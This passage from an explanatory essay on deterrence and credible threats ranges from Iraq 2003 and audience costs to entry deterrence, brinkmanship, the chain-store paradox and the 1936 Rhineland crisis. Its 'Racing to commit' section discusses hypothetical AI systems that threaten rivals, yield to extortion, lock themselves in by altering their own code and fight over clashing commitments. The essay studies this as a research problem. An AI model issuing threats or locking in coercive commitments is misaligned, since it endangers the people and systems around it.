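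Whatever Saddam's reasons, he was risking a war he would lose. Schram suggests he expected a milder response. In 1998, after Iraq turned the inspectors away, the United States bombed it for four days in Operation Desert Fox. Saddam later told the FBI that Iraq could have absorbed another such strike. In one recorded conversation, an adviser predicted that the Americans would use air strikes again and not send troops, because of their experience in Somalia.

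In Schram's model, a rising actor chooses how far to build up without knowing how good its rival is at limited strikes. A rival that is poor at them will go to war if the build-up goes too far, while one that is good at them will only strike. In his numerical example, the rival has a one in five chance of being the kind that goes to war. When limited strikes are fairly weak, building up further gains the rising actor an extra 0.05 against a rival that would only strike, which is not worth the risk. When limited strikes improve, the gain rises to 0.175 and the rising actor takes the risk. Better limited strikes can therefore lead to more full-scale wars. Schram admits that nobody can know how Saddam would have behaved had the United States been less able to bomb from a distance. But Saddam agreed to readmit inspectors in September 2002, under mounting American pressure, which fits Schram's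 account.

Debs and Monteiro argue that by then the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made American officials less confident of detecting a threat in time, and more afraid of what would happen if they failed, especially if Iraq passed a weapon to terrorists. Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly held that the government should treat even a 1% chance of such a disaster as a certainty. The example can reproduce this rule. If the established actor loses 200 instead of 10 when it accepts a build-up, and loses 2 when it attacks, an attack is worth making whenever the chance of a hidden build-up exceeds 1%. With *s* still at 1/2, the rising actor builds only about one time in fifty, the established actor attacks half the time when it has seen nothing, and about 97 attacks in a hundred are mistakes.

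The inspections of 2002 and 2003 produced ambiguous results, and the United States invaded on 20 March 2003. Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and no consistent programme for making them. Western intelligence had failed, but Debs and Monteiro cite the political scientist Robert Jervis, who judged that no responsible analyst could have concluded from the information available that the programmes had ended.

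### Whether the war needs a psychological explanation

*Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (Lake 2010) argued that the governments in Washington and Baghdad deluded themselves, and that explaining the Iraq war required a new theory based on how people actually behave. Debs and Monteiro later disagreed, and Lake replied on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. He accepted that their model could produce a war like the one in Iraq, but doubted that it described what happened there. Everyone in the Bush administration, he wrote, was "absolutely convinced" that Iraq was developing the weapons. If so, they were not weighing a small chance of a hidden programme, and the model does not explain their mistaken certainty.

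Debs and Monteiro replied that officials were not certain that Iraq was arming, but could not rule it out or be sure of noticing in time if Iraq tried later. Debs and Monteiro accepted that misperceptions played a part but denied that they were necessary for war.

If inspectors in the example would notice nine build-ups in ten, a rising actor has no reason to build, and a government that reasons as in the model can trust a clean report. But an official who starts out 80% sure of a hidden build-up should still put the chance at 2 in 7 after a clean report, which is above the 1 in 5 that justifies an attack when a build-up costs 10. Lake noted that the Clinton administration had not shared the Bush administration's belief, which suggests that the belief came partly from the people who held it and not only from Iraq's behaviour.

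But Debs and Monteiro can explain the war without that official. They think American leaders expected a war to be orders of magnitude less damaging than having to deter a nuclear-armed Saddam. With a difference that large, even a slight suspicion is enough to lead to war. They concede, however, that their framework cannot explain why the administration thought an Iraqi bomb would be so damaging.

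Lake's objection about costs is harder to answer. He argues that the administration counted the cost of removing Saddam but ignored the cost of governing Iraq afterwards, perhaps deliberately, because a realistic estimate would have weakened public support. In the original example, a government that expects an attack to cost it 2 needs to be only 20% sure of a hidden build-up to justify attacking. If the true cost is 8, it should be 80% sure. A critic in Washington Monthly added that the plan had included occupying and democratising Iraq from the outset, which a theory about destroying a weapons programme does not obviously explain. The model can explain why a government that expected a low-cost war would fight on thin evidence, but it takes the expected cost as given, and that estimate was one of Washington's worst errors in 2003.

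## Ways to make a threat believable

In the basic game, an established actor that would lose 12 by attacking and 8 by accepting a build-up can deter it by first arranging to forfeit more than 4 if it accepts. Two people could write such a forfeit into a contract, but no court will enforce one against a government for failing to attack its neighbour. Governments and companies have to use other methods, most of which increase the loss from accepting or reduce the loss from attacking. A few take the decision away from whoever made the threat.

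### Pledging in public

Suppose a president announces on television that a rival will never finish its new missile factory. If the rival finishes it and he does nothing, his country has to live with the missiles and he loses standing with voters. Political scientists call this loss of standing an *audience cost*. In the basic game, an audience cost greater than 4 would replace the forfeit. Fearon, who made the idea famous in 1994, expected audience costs to favour democracies, where voters can remove a leader who backs down.

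Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways to make a threat believable, *tying hands* and *sinking costs*. A leader who ties his hands arranges to be worse off later, but only if he backs down. A leader who sinks costs spends money now, for example on mobilising troops, that he cannot recover whatever happens. Only tying hands changes what the leader will do, since sinking costs just reveals what he would have done anyway. Martin (2010) notes in *International Institutions* that scholars had often confused the two.

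Suppose a rising actor doesn't know whether its established rival is badly or lightly exposed to its build-up. The rival would lose 5 by attacking in either case. It would lose 8 by accepting the build-up if it were badly exposed, so it would attack, but only 3 if it were lightly exposed, so it would accept.

A badly exposed actor, which would lose 5 from the rival's build-up, can prove its exposure by spending 4 on a visible show of force that could stop the build-up. A lightly exposed actor would lose only 3 from the build-up, so it would not spend 4 to prevent it.

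A public pledge requires less sacrifice, since the actor making it loses nothing if the build-up stops. It is also available to the lightly exposed actor. An audience cost of 3 would raise that actor's loss from accepting the build-up to 6, so it would then prefer to carry out its threat to attack. Whichever established actor makes the pledge ends up with 0, provided that the rising actor believes it.

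In Fearon's model too, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by only spending money, even though tying their hands creates a greater risk of war. In the example, this risk arises if the rising actor builds anyway, perhaps because it wants the build-up more than anybody knew. A lightly exposed actor that has only spent money will still accept the build-up, but one that has made a pledge will attack, and so fight over something it could have tolerated.

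Unlike a pledge, spending can also fail to show whether an actor would attack. In the basic game, both established actors would lose 8 by accepting the build-up, but the resolved one would lose 5 by attacking and the bluffer would lose 12. Stopping the build-up without a fight therefore saves the resolved actor 5 and the bluffer 8. The bluffer would be willing to spend at least as much on a display as the resolved actor, so the display doesn't distinguish them.

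### Whether voters punish a broken threat

Audience costs are hard to observe because leaders who fear them will avoid making threats they might have to abandon, so historians will find few leaders whom voters punished. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided this problem by surveying Americans about a hypothetical crisis in which a country had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the American president stayed out from the start. In another, he threatened to use force and then did not. Disapproval of him was about 16 percentage points higher in the second version. The penalty grew when the president had escalated further before backing down. Respondents explained their disapproval much as the theory predicts, citing his inconsistency, lost credibility and incompetence.

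A penalty of this kind makes a threat credible only if it exceeds what the leader would lose by fighting. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that Tomz did not make that comparison. A president who would lose 16 points by retreating and 30 by starting a war has good reason to retreat.

Later experiments suggested that leaders can more easily avoid the penalty for backing down. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that the penalty is much smaller when the president can say that new information made backing down sensible. A leader who controls what voters hear can presumably say this at any time. Slantchev argues that leaders can create these audience costs only where institutions protect the media from political manipulation.

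Another experiment, summarised by the research digest PoliSciData, separated two reasons for disapproval that Tomz's comparison had combined. Some respondents punished the president for inconsistency, and others for having threatened force in the first place. The second group's disapproval does not make the threat more credible, because the president incurs it by making the threat and cannot undo it by attacking. Bearce and Cook (2015) call the experimental results as a whole "somewhat mixed".

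In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for audience costs in crises after 1945 and found hardly any. Their main explanation is that leaders avoid the clear commitments the theory depends on. They cite an older study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, which found no threat that created a commitment its maker did not already have. Leaders usually warned of unspecified "grave consequences", and the few who issued plain ultimatums had almost always already decided to fight.

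A vague threat leaves a leader many excuses for not carrying it out. He can say that the rival's action was not the kind he had warned about, that a concession elsewhere made force unnecessary, or that he did respond, by raising the defence budget. These excuses are especially easy to make during a build-up, because it consists of many small steps, few of which obviously defy the warning.

Voters may not care much about consistency. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed military action punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat. Where leaders did face pressure to stand firm, the public had usually wanted a hard line from the start. In 1898, during the confrontation with France over Fashoda on the upper Nile, the British government published its uncompromising diplomatic letters, apparently to make backing down harder. But British opinion was already furious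 about the French advance, so the letters added little pressure. The Suez crisis of 1956 should have been an easy case for the theory, since it involved a clear ultimatum and a show of force, but Snyder and Borghard use it as their example of a democratic government that backed down without voters punishing it for the broken threat.

A pledge also has to convince the rival, who may know little about the politics of the country making it. Snyder and Borghard doubt that authoritarian leaders think about audience costs at all. People tend to see an opponent as a single actor following its own inclinations, so they overlook the pressures on it.

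The historian Marc Trachtenberg studied a dozen great-power crises and found it hard to identify one in which audience costs, the domestic penalties leaders face for backing down from public threats, played much of a role. Such costs probably exist, but leaders avoid exposing themselves to them, which may hide some of them from historians. That caution does not explain why the rivals who gave way seem to have given so little thought to the threatener's voters. A government that staked everything on a public pledge might well gain from it, but few have been willing to try.

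### Costs paid in advance

An established actor can also make its threat believable by paying some of the expenses of an attack in advance. Suppose it would lose 12 by attacking, and 5 of that is expenses it could pay beforehand, such as buying the weapons or moving its own civilians out of range. Once it has paid them, it would lose only 7 more by attacking, compared with 8 by accepting the build-up. It would therefore attack if the rising actor built up, so the rising actor holds back. The established actor ends up with −5 instead of −8. This is worse than the 0 it could get from a successful pledge, but paying in advance does not depend on voters.

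In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) describes *reducible costs*, which an actor can partly recover by carrying out its threat. Fearon's sunk costs, by contrast, do not affect the choice between fighting and giving way. Quek also describes *installment costs*, which an actor will pay over time whether or not anyone challenges it, such as the upkeep of a foreign base.

Quek finds reducible costs in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. When President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba, he also said that he had evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantánamo. The evacuation did not improve America's chance of winning a war, but it reduced what America stood to lose in one. A few days later, Soviet military intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev received this report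 just before he wrote a letter proposing a settlement. The letter cannot be attributed to the hospital report alone, because the same batch of intelligence included news that American forces were on high alert and a journalist's tip that an invasion was close.

To compare the mechanisms, Quek ran four experiments with 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory, and that the threat had cost X 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Each participant saw one kind of cost and judged how likely X was to carry out its threat. Sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made the threat more believable only at 10, while reducible costs did so even at 2.

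The scenario has no history, no named countries and no armies, so it tests whether people follow the logic but gives little evidence of how a defence ministry would react. In an earlier experiment by Quek, participants played the game themselves. Those with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, but opponents gave way equally often whether or not a player had sunk costs.

Real preparations usually combine several mechanisms. Mobilising troops costs money that the government can't recover, but it also raises the chance of winning a war, which makes fighting more attractive. In Fearon's model, nobody pays for a signal and then backs down, though he admitted that real leaders sometimes do. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, included both effects of mobilisation in one model and found that bluffing becomes possible, so a rival who sees a government mobilise can't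 be sure that it intends to fight.

### Spare capacity

Economists have studied the same device in companies that want to keep competitors out. An incumbent firm earns 10 as a monopolist. If a competitor enters, the incumbent earns 5 by sharing the market and 2 by starting a price war, so it shares. The competitor foresees this and enters, because a threat of a price war would be as empty as the hardware shop owner's.

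Now suppose the incumbent first spends 4 on extra production capacity. It would use this capacity only in a price war, where it would earn back the 4.

| Incumbent's profit | Without extra capacity | With extra capacity |
|---|---|---|
| No entry | 10 | 6 |
| Entry, market shared | 5 | 1 |
| Entry, price war | 2 | 2 |

If the entrant comes in, the incumbent now prefers a price war (2) to sharing the market (1). The entrant would lose 1 in a price war, so it stays out, and the incumbent keeps 6. The incumbent has given up 4 of its monopoly profit, but 6 is still more than the 5 it would get from sharing without the added capacity. This works only in a narrow range, when the capacity costs between 3 and 5. Below 3, the incumbent would still share the market after entry, and above 5, it would do better to skip the investment and let the entrant in.

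The incumbent has to spend the money on something that helps it in a price war. If it spent 4 on a headquarters, sharing would bring it 1 and a price war would bring it −2, so it would still share. The incumbent must also be unable to undo the purchase. If it could sell the unused capacity for 2, sharing would bring it 3, and the threat would no longer be believable.

The economist Michael Spence proposed in 1977 that firms hold idle capacity to deter entry. The lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation* explain that his result failed Selten's test because the incumbent would not want to use all that capacity once a competitor had entered. *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (Dixit, 1979) corrected this by asking how an investment changes the incumbent's best response after entry. In Dixit's version, the incumbent never installs capacity that it will leave idle. In *Capacity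 Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry* (Deneckere and Faith, 2000), firms choose their capacity first and then compete on price, and idle capacity can again deter entry, as in the example above.

An entrant can also use capacity to threaten an incumbent. Ramey's *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction* considers incumbents that would save large running costs by closing down. The entrant may then install so much capacity that the incumbent prefers to leave. To prevent this, the incumbent usually has to start with less capacity, which is the opposite of Dixit's advice.

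Evidence that firms build capacity to keep others out is thin. Lieberman (1987), in *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry*, examined 38 chemical products and found that incumbents rarely did so. They held spare capacity mostly for ordinary reasons, such as fluctuating demand and plants that come only in large sizes.

The best-known company suspected of expanding to deter rivals is the chemical company DuPont, which greatly increased its production of titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint, in the 1970s. The Federal Trade Commission, the American competition authority, accused DuPont of trying to monopolise the market but dismissed the case in 1980. DuPont had a cheaper process than its competitors and expected demand to grow, so expansion made sense even if it deterred nobody. It will be similarly unclear whether AI companies that buy computing capacity ahead of their rivals are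 doing so to deter them.

Firms can react before a competitor arrives. *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2008) studied American routes where Southwest Airlines, a low-cost carrier, served both airports but did not yet fly between them. Other airlines cut their fares on these routes, and more than half of Southwest's total effect on fares came before it began flying the route. The paper found mixed evidence on whether the airlines were trying to keep Southwest out or only preparing for its arrival. A low fare is also a weak commitment, because an airline can raise it again the next day.

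### Troops in the way

During the Cold War, the United States kept a small garrison in West Berlin, deep inside communist East Germany. It could not have stopped a Soviet attack or slowed it much. Schelling thought its purpose was to be in the way. An attack would have killed American soldiers, and a president who might have abandoned a foreign city would have found it much harder to ignore their deaths. Strategists call such a force a *tripwire*. In the basic game, the soldiers' deaths would add to the 8 that the established actor loses by doing nothing.

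A tripwire force fails if the government can bear the loss of its soldiers. After a bomb killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut in October 1983, the United States did not go to war, and it withdrew from the city a few months later. The servicemen were there as peacekeepers, not as a tripwire, but the case shows that soldiers' deaths can also give a government a reason to withdraw.

Tripwires are of little use against build-ups. Soldiers on a border stand in an invader's path, but a rival can build a reactor on its own territory without confronting them. An established actor could guard an ally that the rival might later attack. That would make the build-up less valuable to the rival but wouldn't prevent it.

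### Automatic response

The most extreme way to remove the option of backing down is to hand the decision to someone or something that will not change course. The film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), on which Schelling advised, features a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the Soviet Union. The machine fails to deter an attack because the Soviets have not yet told anyone about it. The real Soviet Union later built a system called Dead Hand, intended to make nuclear retaliation possible even after an attack had killed the leadership. A leader can achieve something similar without a machine by persuading a rival that he is mad, as President Nixon tried to do with North Vietnam.

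An automatic response must rarely go off by mistake. Suppose an automatic attack deters a rival's build-up perfectly but has a probability *f* of being launched in error. If its owner would lose 12 from the attack and 8 from accepting the build-up, the automatic system is worth having as long as 12*f* is below 8. But if the attack would start a nuclear war in which the owner loses 8,000, *f* must be below one in a thousand. Automatic backing is most needed for threats that no sane person would carry out, and those are also the threats for which a mistake does the most damage.

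Mistakes would also be more frequent with build-ups. A missile attack is unmistakable once it lands, whereas intelligence services were wrong about Iraq's weapons programme for years after it had ended.

Reiter (2025), in *Untied Hands*, argues that governments understand these dangers and have avoided all such devices, both during the Cold War and since. He says they give up some credibility so that they can stay out of the wrong war. This directly challenges Schelling, who advised states to tie their hands and also claimed that they do so. Reiter accepts that Schelling was trying to solve a real problem. The United States had promised to defend distant countries at the risk of its own destruction, and its rivals had reason to doubt that promise.

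### Leaving something to chance

Schelling also described a threat that does not require anyone to choose disaster. A government that would never deliberately start a nuclear war can still send ships and aircraft close to its rival's, where an accident or a frightened officer might start one. The rival can end the danger by giving way. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance", and the tactic is usually called *brinkmanship*.

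Suppose a war would cost each side 60. The build-up is worth 10 to the rising actor, and accepting it would cost the established actor 8. The established actor's threat of certain war is not credible, because war would cost it more than accepting the build-up. But it would run a risk of war of up to 8 in 60, or about 13%, if that would make the rising actor stop. The rising actor would lose both the 60 and the 10 in a war, so it would run a risk of up to 10 in 70, or about 14%, if that would make the established actor accept the build-up. If both know these limits and the danger rises slowly, the established actor gives way first. If accepting the build-up would cost the established actor 20 instead of 8, it would tolerate a risk of one third, and the rising actor would give way first.

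Brinkmanship favours whichever side has more at stake relative to what it would lose in a war, so it doesn't help an established actor that cares less than its rival. It also requires a danger that neither side fully controls, because the rival would expect a leader who could remove the risk at the last moment to do so.

The Cuban missile crisis is the standard example of success. Khrushchev gave way because events might have slipped out of control. Reiter disputes that governments deliberately create such risks, and says that crises almost never turn into wars nobody wanted. If he is right, crises are safer than many people fear. Threats that depend on accidents are also weaker, because a rival that has seen dozens of dangerous confrontations end peacefully may reasonably decide to wait longer before giving in.

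### Racing to commit

All these devices work better for whoever uses them first. Suppose the established actor stakes 5 on stopping the build-up. It would then lose 13 by accepting the build-up and 12 by attacking. If the rising actor learns of this in time, it does not build, and both get 0. But the rising actor might act first and stake 7 on finishing. It would then lose 7 by stopping and only 6 if attacked, so it will build even if it expects an attack. An established actor that learns of this in time will not bind itself, because it would lose 8 by accepting and 12 by attacking. If each commits before learning of the other's commitment, the rising actor builds, the established actor attacks, and they lose 6 and 12 respectively.

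Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, worries that advanced AI systems could make commitments too early, while they still know little. He considers agents that judge every action only by its expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten others whenever it expects them to give in, and will itself give in to any credible threat unless it worries enough about its reputation. Two such agents would both gain from learning more before they commit, but each has a reason to commit early.

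Well-intentioned commitments can still lead to conflict. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies, but they define bullying by different rules of fair division. Suppose they have 10 units to share, and the first can use at most 6. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains, gives them 5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, so the first receives 3.75 and the second 6.25. If the first system commits to the Nash solution and the second to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each sees the share the other claims as extortion, and they fight.

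People seldom lock themselves into a threat before learning what their opponents want, partly because they are bad at committing themselves. Snyder and Borghard think that unnecessary wars would be far more frequent if leaders followed Schelling's advice and did this. Vague threats give leaders time to learn what their opponents want. Kokotajlo replies that an AI system might bind itself simply by altering its own code. He was not certain that early commitment is a big problem, and said he held his claims weakly.

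The same ability might also help. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements research agenda* (2026), the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that AI systems could make commitments that depend on each other's commitments, such as to cooperate only with a system that has adopted the same rule. This would avoid some fights, but the Center warns that systems able to commit could also lock in incompatible demands. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an AI system should avoid predicting its rival until it has settled its own commitment. Four days later its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the scheme could keep a small overlap between the two sides' demands from ending in disaster.

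## Early shows of resolve and what they teach a rival

A government can also try to make its threats believable by fighting over something small, so that nobody challenges it over something large. This reasoning has helped keep countries at war. *What American Credibility Myth?* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2016) cites a 1965 Defense Department memo in which protecting America's reputation made up 70% of the case for staying in Vietnam.

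### The chain-store paradox

Selten, who required threats to be optimal at every point in a game, also devised the standard example of this problem. A chain store has branches in twenty towns, and in each town one competitor is thinking of opening a shop. The competitors decide one after another, and each sees what happened in the earlier towns.

| What happens in a town | Chain store | Competitor |
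|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 5 | 1 |
| Competitor enters, store shares the market | 2 | 2 |
| Competitor enters, store starts a price war | 0 | 0 |

Fighting the first few competitors seems like the obvious choice for the store. If three price wars deterred the other seventeen, the store would earn 85, compared with 40 from sharing the market in every town.

Reasoning backwards from the last town gives a different answer. The store has no later competitors to deter there, so it would rather share the market and earn 2 than fight and earn 0. The last competitor knows this and enters, even if the store has fought all nineteen earlier competitors. A price war in the nineteenth town therefore can't prevent entry in the twentieth, so the store has no reason to start one. The same argument applies to each earlier town, so all twenty competitors enter and the store never fights.

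In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) warned readers not to treat its story as a model of a real situation. He found no fault in the logic but did not expect sensible people to follow it, and he thought explaining their behaviour would require a theory of limited rationality.

### A doubt of one in a thousand

Two pairs of economists later found an explanation in which everyone is rational. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, supposed that the competitors cannot quite rule out that the store is tough, meaning that it prefers a price war to sharing. An ordinary store has the payoffs in the table. The store knows which kind it is, but the competitors can only judge by what it does.

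With these payoffs, a competitor stays out if it thinks the probability of a price war is at least 1/2. An ordinary store never fights in the last town, so the last competitor stays out only if it thinks the probability that the store is tough is at least 1/2.

In the nineteenth town an ordinary store may fight to look tough. If ordinary stores never fought there, a price war would prove toughness, so an ordinary store would gain by starting one. But if they always fought, a price war would not change the last competitor's belief that the store is tough. In equilibrium an ordinary store fights just often enough that a price war raises this belief to exactly 1/2. Half of all price wars in the nineteenth town must then come from tough stores, so the chance of a price war is twice the chance that the store is tough. If the competitor in that town thinks the store has a 1/4 chance of being tough,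 it expects a fight with probability 1/2, which is enough to keep it out.

Repeating this step halves the required belief each time.

| Competitors left, including the one deciding | Belief in a tough store that keeps it out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/8 |
| 5 | 1/32 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 |

A suspicion held with a probability of about one in a thousand is enough to deter the first of ten competitors, but not the last.

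Suppose all the competitors start with a belief of 1/10 that the store is not ordinary. The first seventeen stay out. The eighteenth enters, because only a belief of at least 1/8 would deter it. An ordinary store then fights one time in three. If the store shares, everyone knows that it is ordinary, and the last two competitors also enter. If it fights, the last two competitors' belief rises from 1/10 to 1/4.

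Both tough and ordinary stores would fight a price war in one of the first towns, so competitors who saw one would still put the chance of a tough store at 1/10. By fighting early, an ordinary store only avoids proving that it is weak, as it would by sharing the market. Governments that fight to demonstrate resolve may therefore gain less than they think, although giving way could still do them great harm.

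Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached the same result by assuming a different doubt. In their model, competitors suspect that the incumbent store may be following a simple rule, such as always fighting or always sharing. Milgrom also pointed out that the store might fight to protect its reputation even if every competitor knew it was ordinary, as long as each was unsure whether the others knew.

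One possible real case that Milgrom and Roberts mention is shipping lines' use of "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers, though they admit it is hard to tell whether the lines cut prices to deter later entrants. Another is the price wars that broke out when Procter & Gamble brought its Folger's coffee to the eastern United States, where Maxwell House was established. Milgrom and Roberts think those price wars may have been central to Procter & Gamble's decision not to enter New York City.

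The theory also requires competitors to read a price war as a sign of toughness. Kreps and Wilson found equilibria in which competitors read it as a sign of weakness, so that even a tough store prefers to share the market. They set these equilibria aside as implausible, which seems reasonable for stores, but governments are harder to read. In 1975, soon after the fall of South Vietnam, Cambodia seized the American container ship *Mayaguez*, and the Ford administration responded aggressively to show that it was still resolute. An observer who knew this motive could have taken the response as a sign of worry.

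A rival may also have a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson examined a single competitor with repeated chances to enter, who might gain from entering even when the store fights. The first side to give way reveals that it is weak and loses the rest of the contest. Each side therefore usually keeps fighting, with a small chance of giving up each round, and both lose money while the fight lasts. An early show of resolve that would have deterred twenty separate shopkeepers can start a long fight with one determined opponent.

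### What makes a show of resolve worth its cost

A price war costs the store 2, and each later competitor that stays out is worth 3 to it. If only one town remains, the store should fight only if that lowers the chance of entry there by at least two thirds. If ten remain, an average reduction of one fifteenth per town is enough. Milgrom and Roberts also found that a reputation is worth more when its owner will have more chances to use it.

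The store must also care enough about those later towns. In Kreps and Wilson's model, an ordinary store with these payoffs gives way to the first competitor if it values profit in the next town at less than 40% of the same profit now. Every competitor then stays out only if it believes there is at least a 1/2 chance that the store will fight, as if its town were the last. The 40% can also represent the chance that another challenge will come.

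An early show of resolve also deters later challengers only if they think their case is similar to the earlier one. The twenty towns in the chain-store game are identical, but real disputes can differ. A government that fights for a border province shows that it cares about territory, which may reveal little about whether it would bomb a rival's reactor.

A build-up that would settle a rivalry resembles the last town even if it comes at the start, because the established actor will have no later challengers to deter. Some people expect a race to build advanced AI to be such a contest. A record of firmness in earlier disputes helps less here, since the rival can see that one reason for that firmness is gone. The credibility of the threat then depends on whether, in the basic game, the established actor would lose less by attacking than by accepting the build-up.

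### The Rhineland, March 1936

People who argue for standing firm early most often cite Hitler's move into the Rhineland, the part of Germany nearest to France, Belgium and Luxembourg. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles banned German troops and fortifications west of the Rhine and within fifty kilometres east of it. Germany accepted the ban again in the Locarno treaties of 1925, which Britain and Italy promised to uphold.

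On 7 March 1936 Hitler sent some 20,000 soldiers into the demilitarized Rhineland. Only about 3,000 of them crossed the Rhine, with orders to fight a delaying action if the French attacked. The war minister, Werner von Blomberg, soon wanted to pull them back. Hitler later said that if France had marched, Germany would have had to withdraw in disgrace.

France had expected the move for months, but French intelligence put the German force at nearly 300,000 because it counted police, labour battalions and party militias as soldiers. Similar mistakes were common at the time. A HistoryNet review of the historian Joseph Maiolo's book on the arms race describes how bad intelligence led Hitler's opponents to overestimate the military he was building.

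When German troops entered the Rhineland, the French army had no force ready for a quick, limited advance. Its commander, Maurice Gamelin, told ministers that resisting would require mobilisation. A general election was a few weeks away, and the ministers would not mobilise without British support, which Britain did not offer. Three weeks earlier, Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden had suggested bargaining away the demilitarised zone while it was still worth something. According to the French foreign minister, Pierre-Étienne Flandin, Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin told him that Britain could not accept even one chance in a hundred of war.

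France would probably have lost much less by attacking than its leaders believed. In the basic game, though, a government decides based on the loss it expects, so France's overestimate of German strength protected Hitler as much as a larger army would have.

Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argue that British leaders wanted to delay war with Germany until Britain was stronger. By the time of the Rhineland crisis, these leaders thought that the military balance had already shifted in Germany's favour, and that British rearmament would reverse the shift by the end of the decade. They understood the Nazi threat and did not expect concessions to prevent war in the end.

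The two-period example shows why a state that expects to grow stronger puts up with a lot. Suppose Britain has a 0.4 chance of winning now and expects 0.6 later. War at once would bring it 0.4 in each period minus the 0.1 cost of war, or 0.7 in total. By waiting, it can count on 0.5 in the second period (0.6 − 0.1), so it prefers peace as long as it gets at least 0.2 of the first-period prize. If it expected to stay at 0.4, it could count on only 0.3 later and would insist on 0.4 now. Expecting to grow stronger therefore halves what Britain needs today, but its patience looks like weakness to everyone watching.

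The calculation depends on Britain gaining on Germany during the delay. In some ways it did, since by 1940 it had radar stations and modern fighters that it had lacked in 1936. But Germany used the same years to annex Austria, break up Czechoslovakia and take over the Czech arms factories.

### Whether resistance would have stopped Hitler

The usual lesson drawn from 1936 is that firmness would have prevented the Second World War. The American Conservative describes how American writers have used this lesson to argue for an assertive foreign policy, and recommends a book that disputes it, *From Hitler's Germany to Saddam's Iraq* by the political scientist Scott Silverstone. Silverstone thinks historians have overlooked one of Britain's reasons for rejecting force in 1936. British leaders feared that an attack would not solve their security problem and would leave behind an unstable political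 order that few would accept as legitimate.

In 1936 a French advance could probably have driven German troops out of the Rhineland, but unless the French stayed, Germany could have gone on rearming and tried again. France had already attempted a similar occupation in 1923, when French and Belgian troops entered the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial district, because Germany had fallen behind on its war reparations. The occupation united Germans in resistance and isolated France, and the troops left two years later.

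If France had advanced into the Rhineland in 1936, Hitler would have learned that it was willing to fight on its own border while it had the stronger army. He would have learned little about whether France would fight for Czechoslovakia two years later, against a much stronger Germany. A humiliation might have weakened him at home, perhaps enough for his generals to remove him, but nobody can know that.

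A better argument for resisting was that an undefended Rhineland let France threaten to march into western Germany if Hitler attacked its allies in the east. Once Germany had fortified the zone, that threat would be far harder to carry out. The move was therefore a build-up as well as a test of French resolve, and France had good reason to stop it even if Hitler would have drawn no conclusion about French character. In Powell's account, conceding a mountain pass likewise makes the next demand harder to resist.

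### The case against reputation

Hitler's remarks suggest that he judged his opponents partly by their interests and power and partly by their past behavior. In November 1937 he told his commanders that Britain, and probably France, had already written off Czechoslovakia. He attributed this to Britain's difficulties in its empire and its dread of another long war. In August 1939 he called his enemies little worms and said that he had seen them at Munich, where Britain and France had agreed the year before to give him part of Czechoslovakia.

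In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), the political scientist Daryl Press studied what German leaders said about Britain and France in the crises before the Second World War, and how American and British officials judged Soviet threats over Berlin and Cuba. These leaders and officials considered an opponent's military power and what it had at stake, and Press found no evidence that they predicted its behaviour from its record of backing down. Between 1958 and 1961, for example, Khrushchev repeatedly let his deadlines over Berlin pass without acting, yet Western officials continued to take his threats seriously.

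Ted Hopf and Jonathan Mercer had reached similar conclusions. Hopf found that Soviet leaders inferred nothing about American behaviour in Europe or East Asia from what the United States did in less important regions. Mercer, drawing on psychology, argued that leaders attribute an adversary's retreat to its circumstances and its firmness to its character. If so, states can earn a reputation for resolve but not for weakness. This is nearly the reverse of the first towns of the chain-store game, where giving in would reveal weakness but fighting reveals almost nothing.

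### The case for reputation

*Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015) argues that sceptics looked for the effects of reputation in the wrong place. In the models, past conduct matters because it changes what observers believe about a state's interests. An official who says that Britain doesn't care about some distant islands may have learned this from Britain's earlier retreats, even if he never mentions them. Officials also concentrate on new information during a crisis, such as troop movements, because they have already taken the past into account. The effects of a reputation should therefore show up earlier, when a government decides whether to start a dispute.

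Their example is the Argentine invasion of the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, in 1982. Argentina's foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, believed that Britain had preferred negotiation to force ever since Suez in 1956, and most recently in Rhodesia. The junta was confident that Britain would not fight. Its members discussed these precedents before the invasion, so a historian who studied only the weeks that followed would find no direct sign that reputation had mattered. (They were also wrong, since Britain sent a fleet and retook the islands.)

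To test the idea more widely, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used a data set of 2,332 military incidents between states from 1816 to 2001, including threats and shows of force as well as fighting. They counted a state as having backed down if it yielded without using force, gave each retreat less weight every year, and dropped it after ten years. They then compared states by how often others started new disputes with them.

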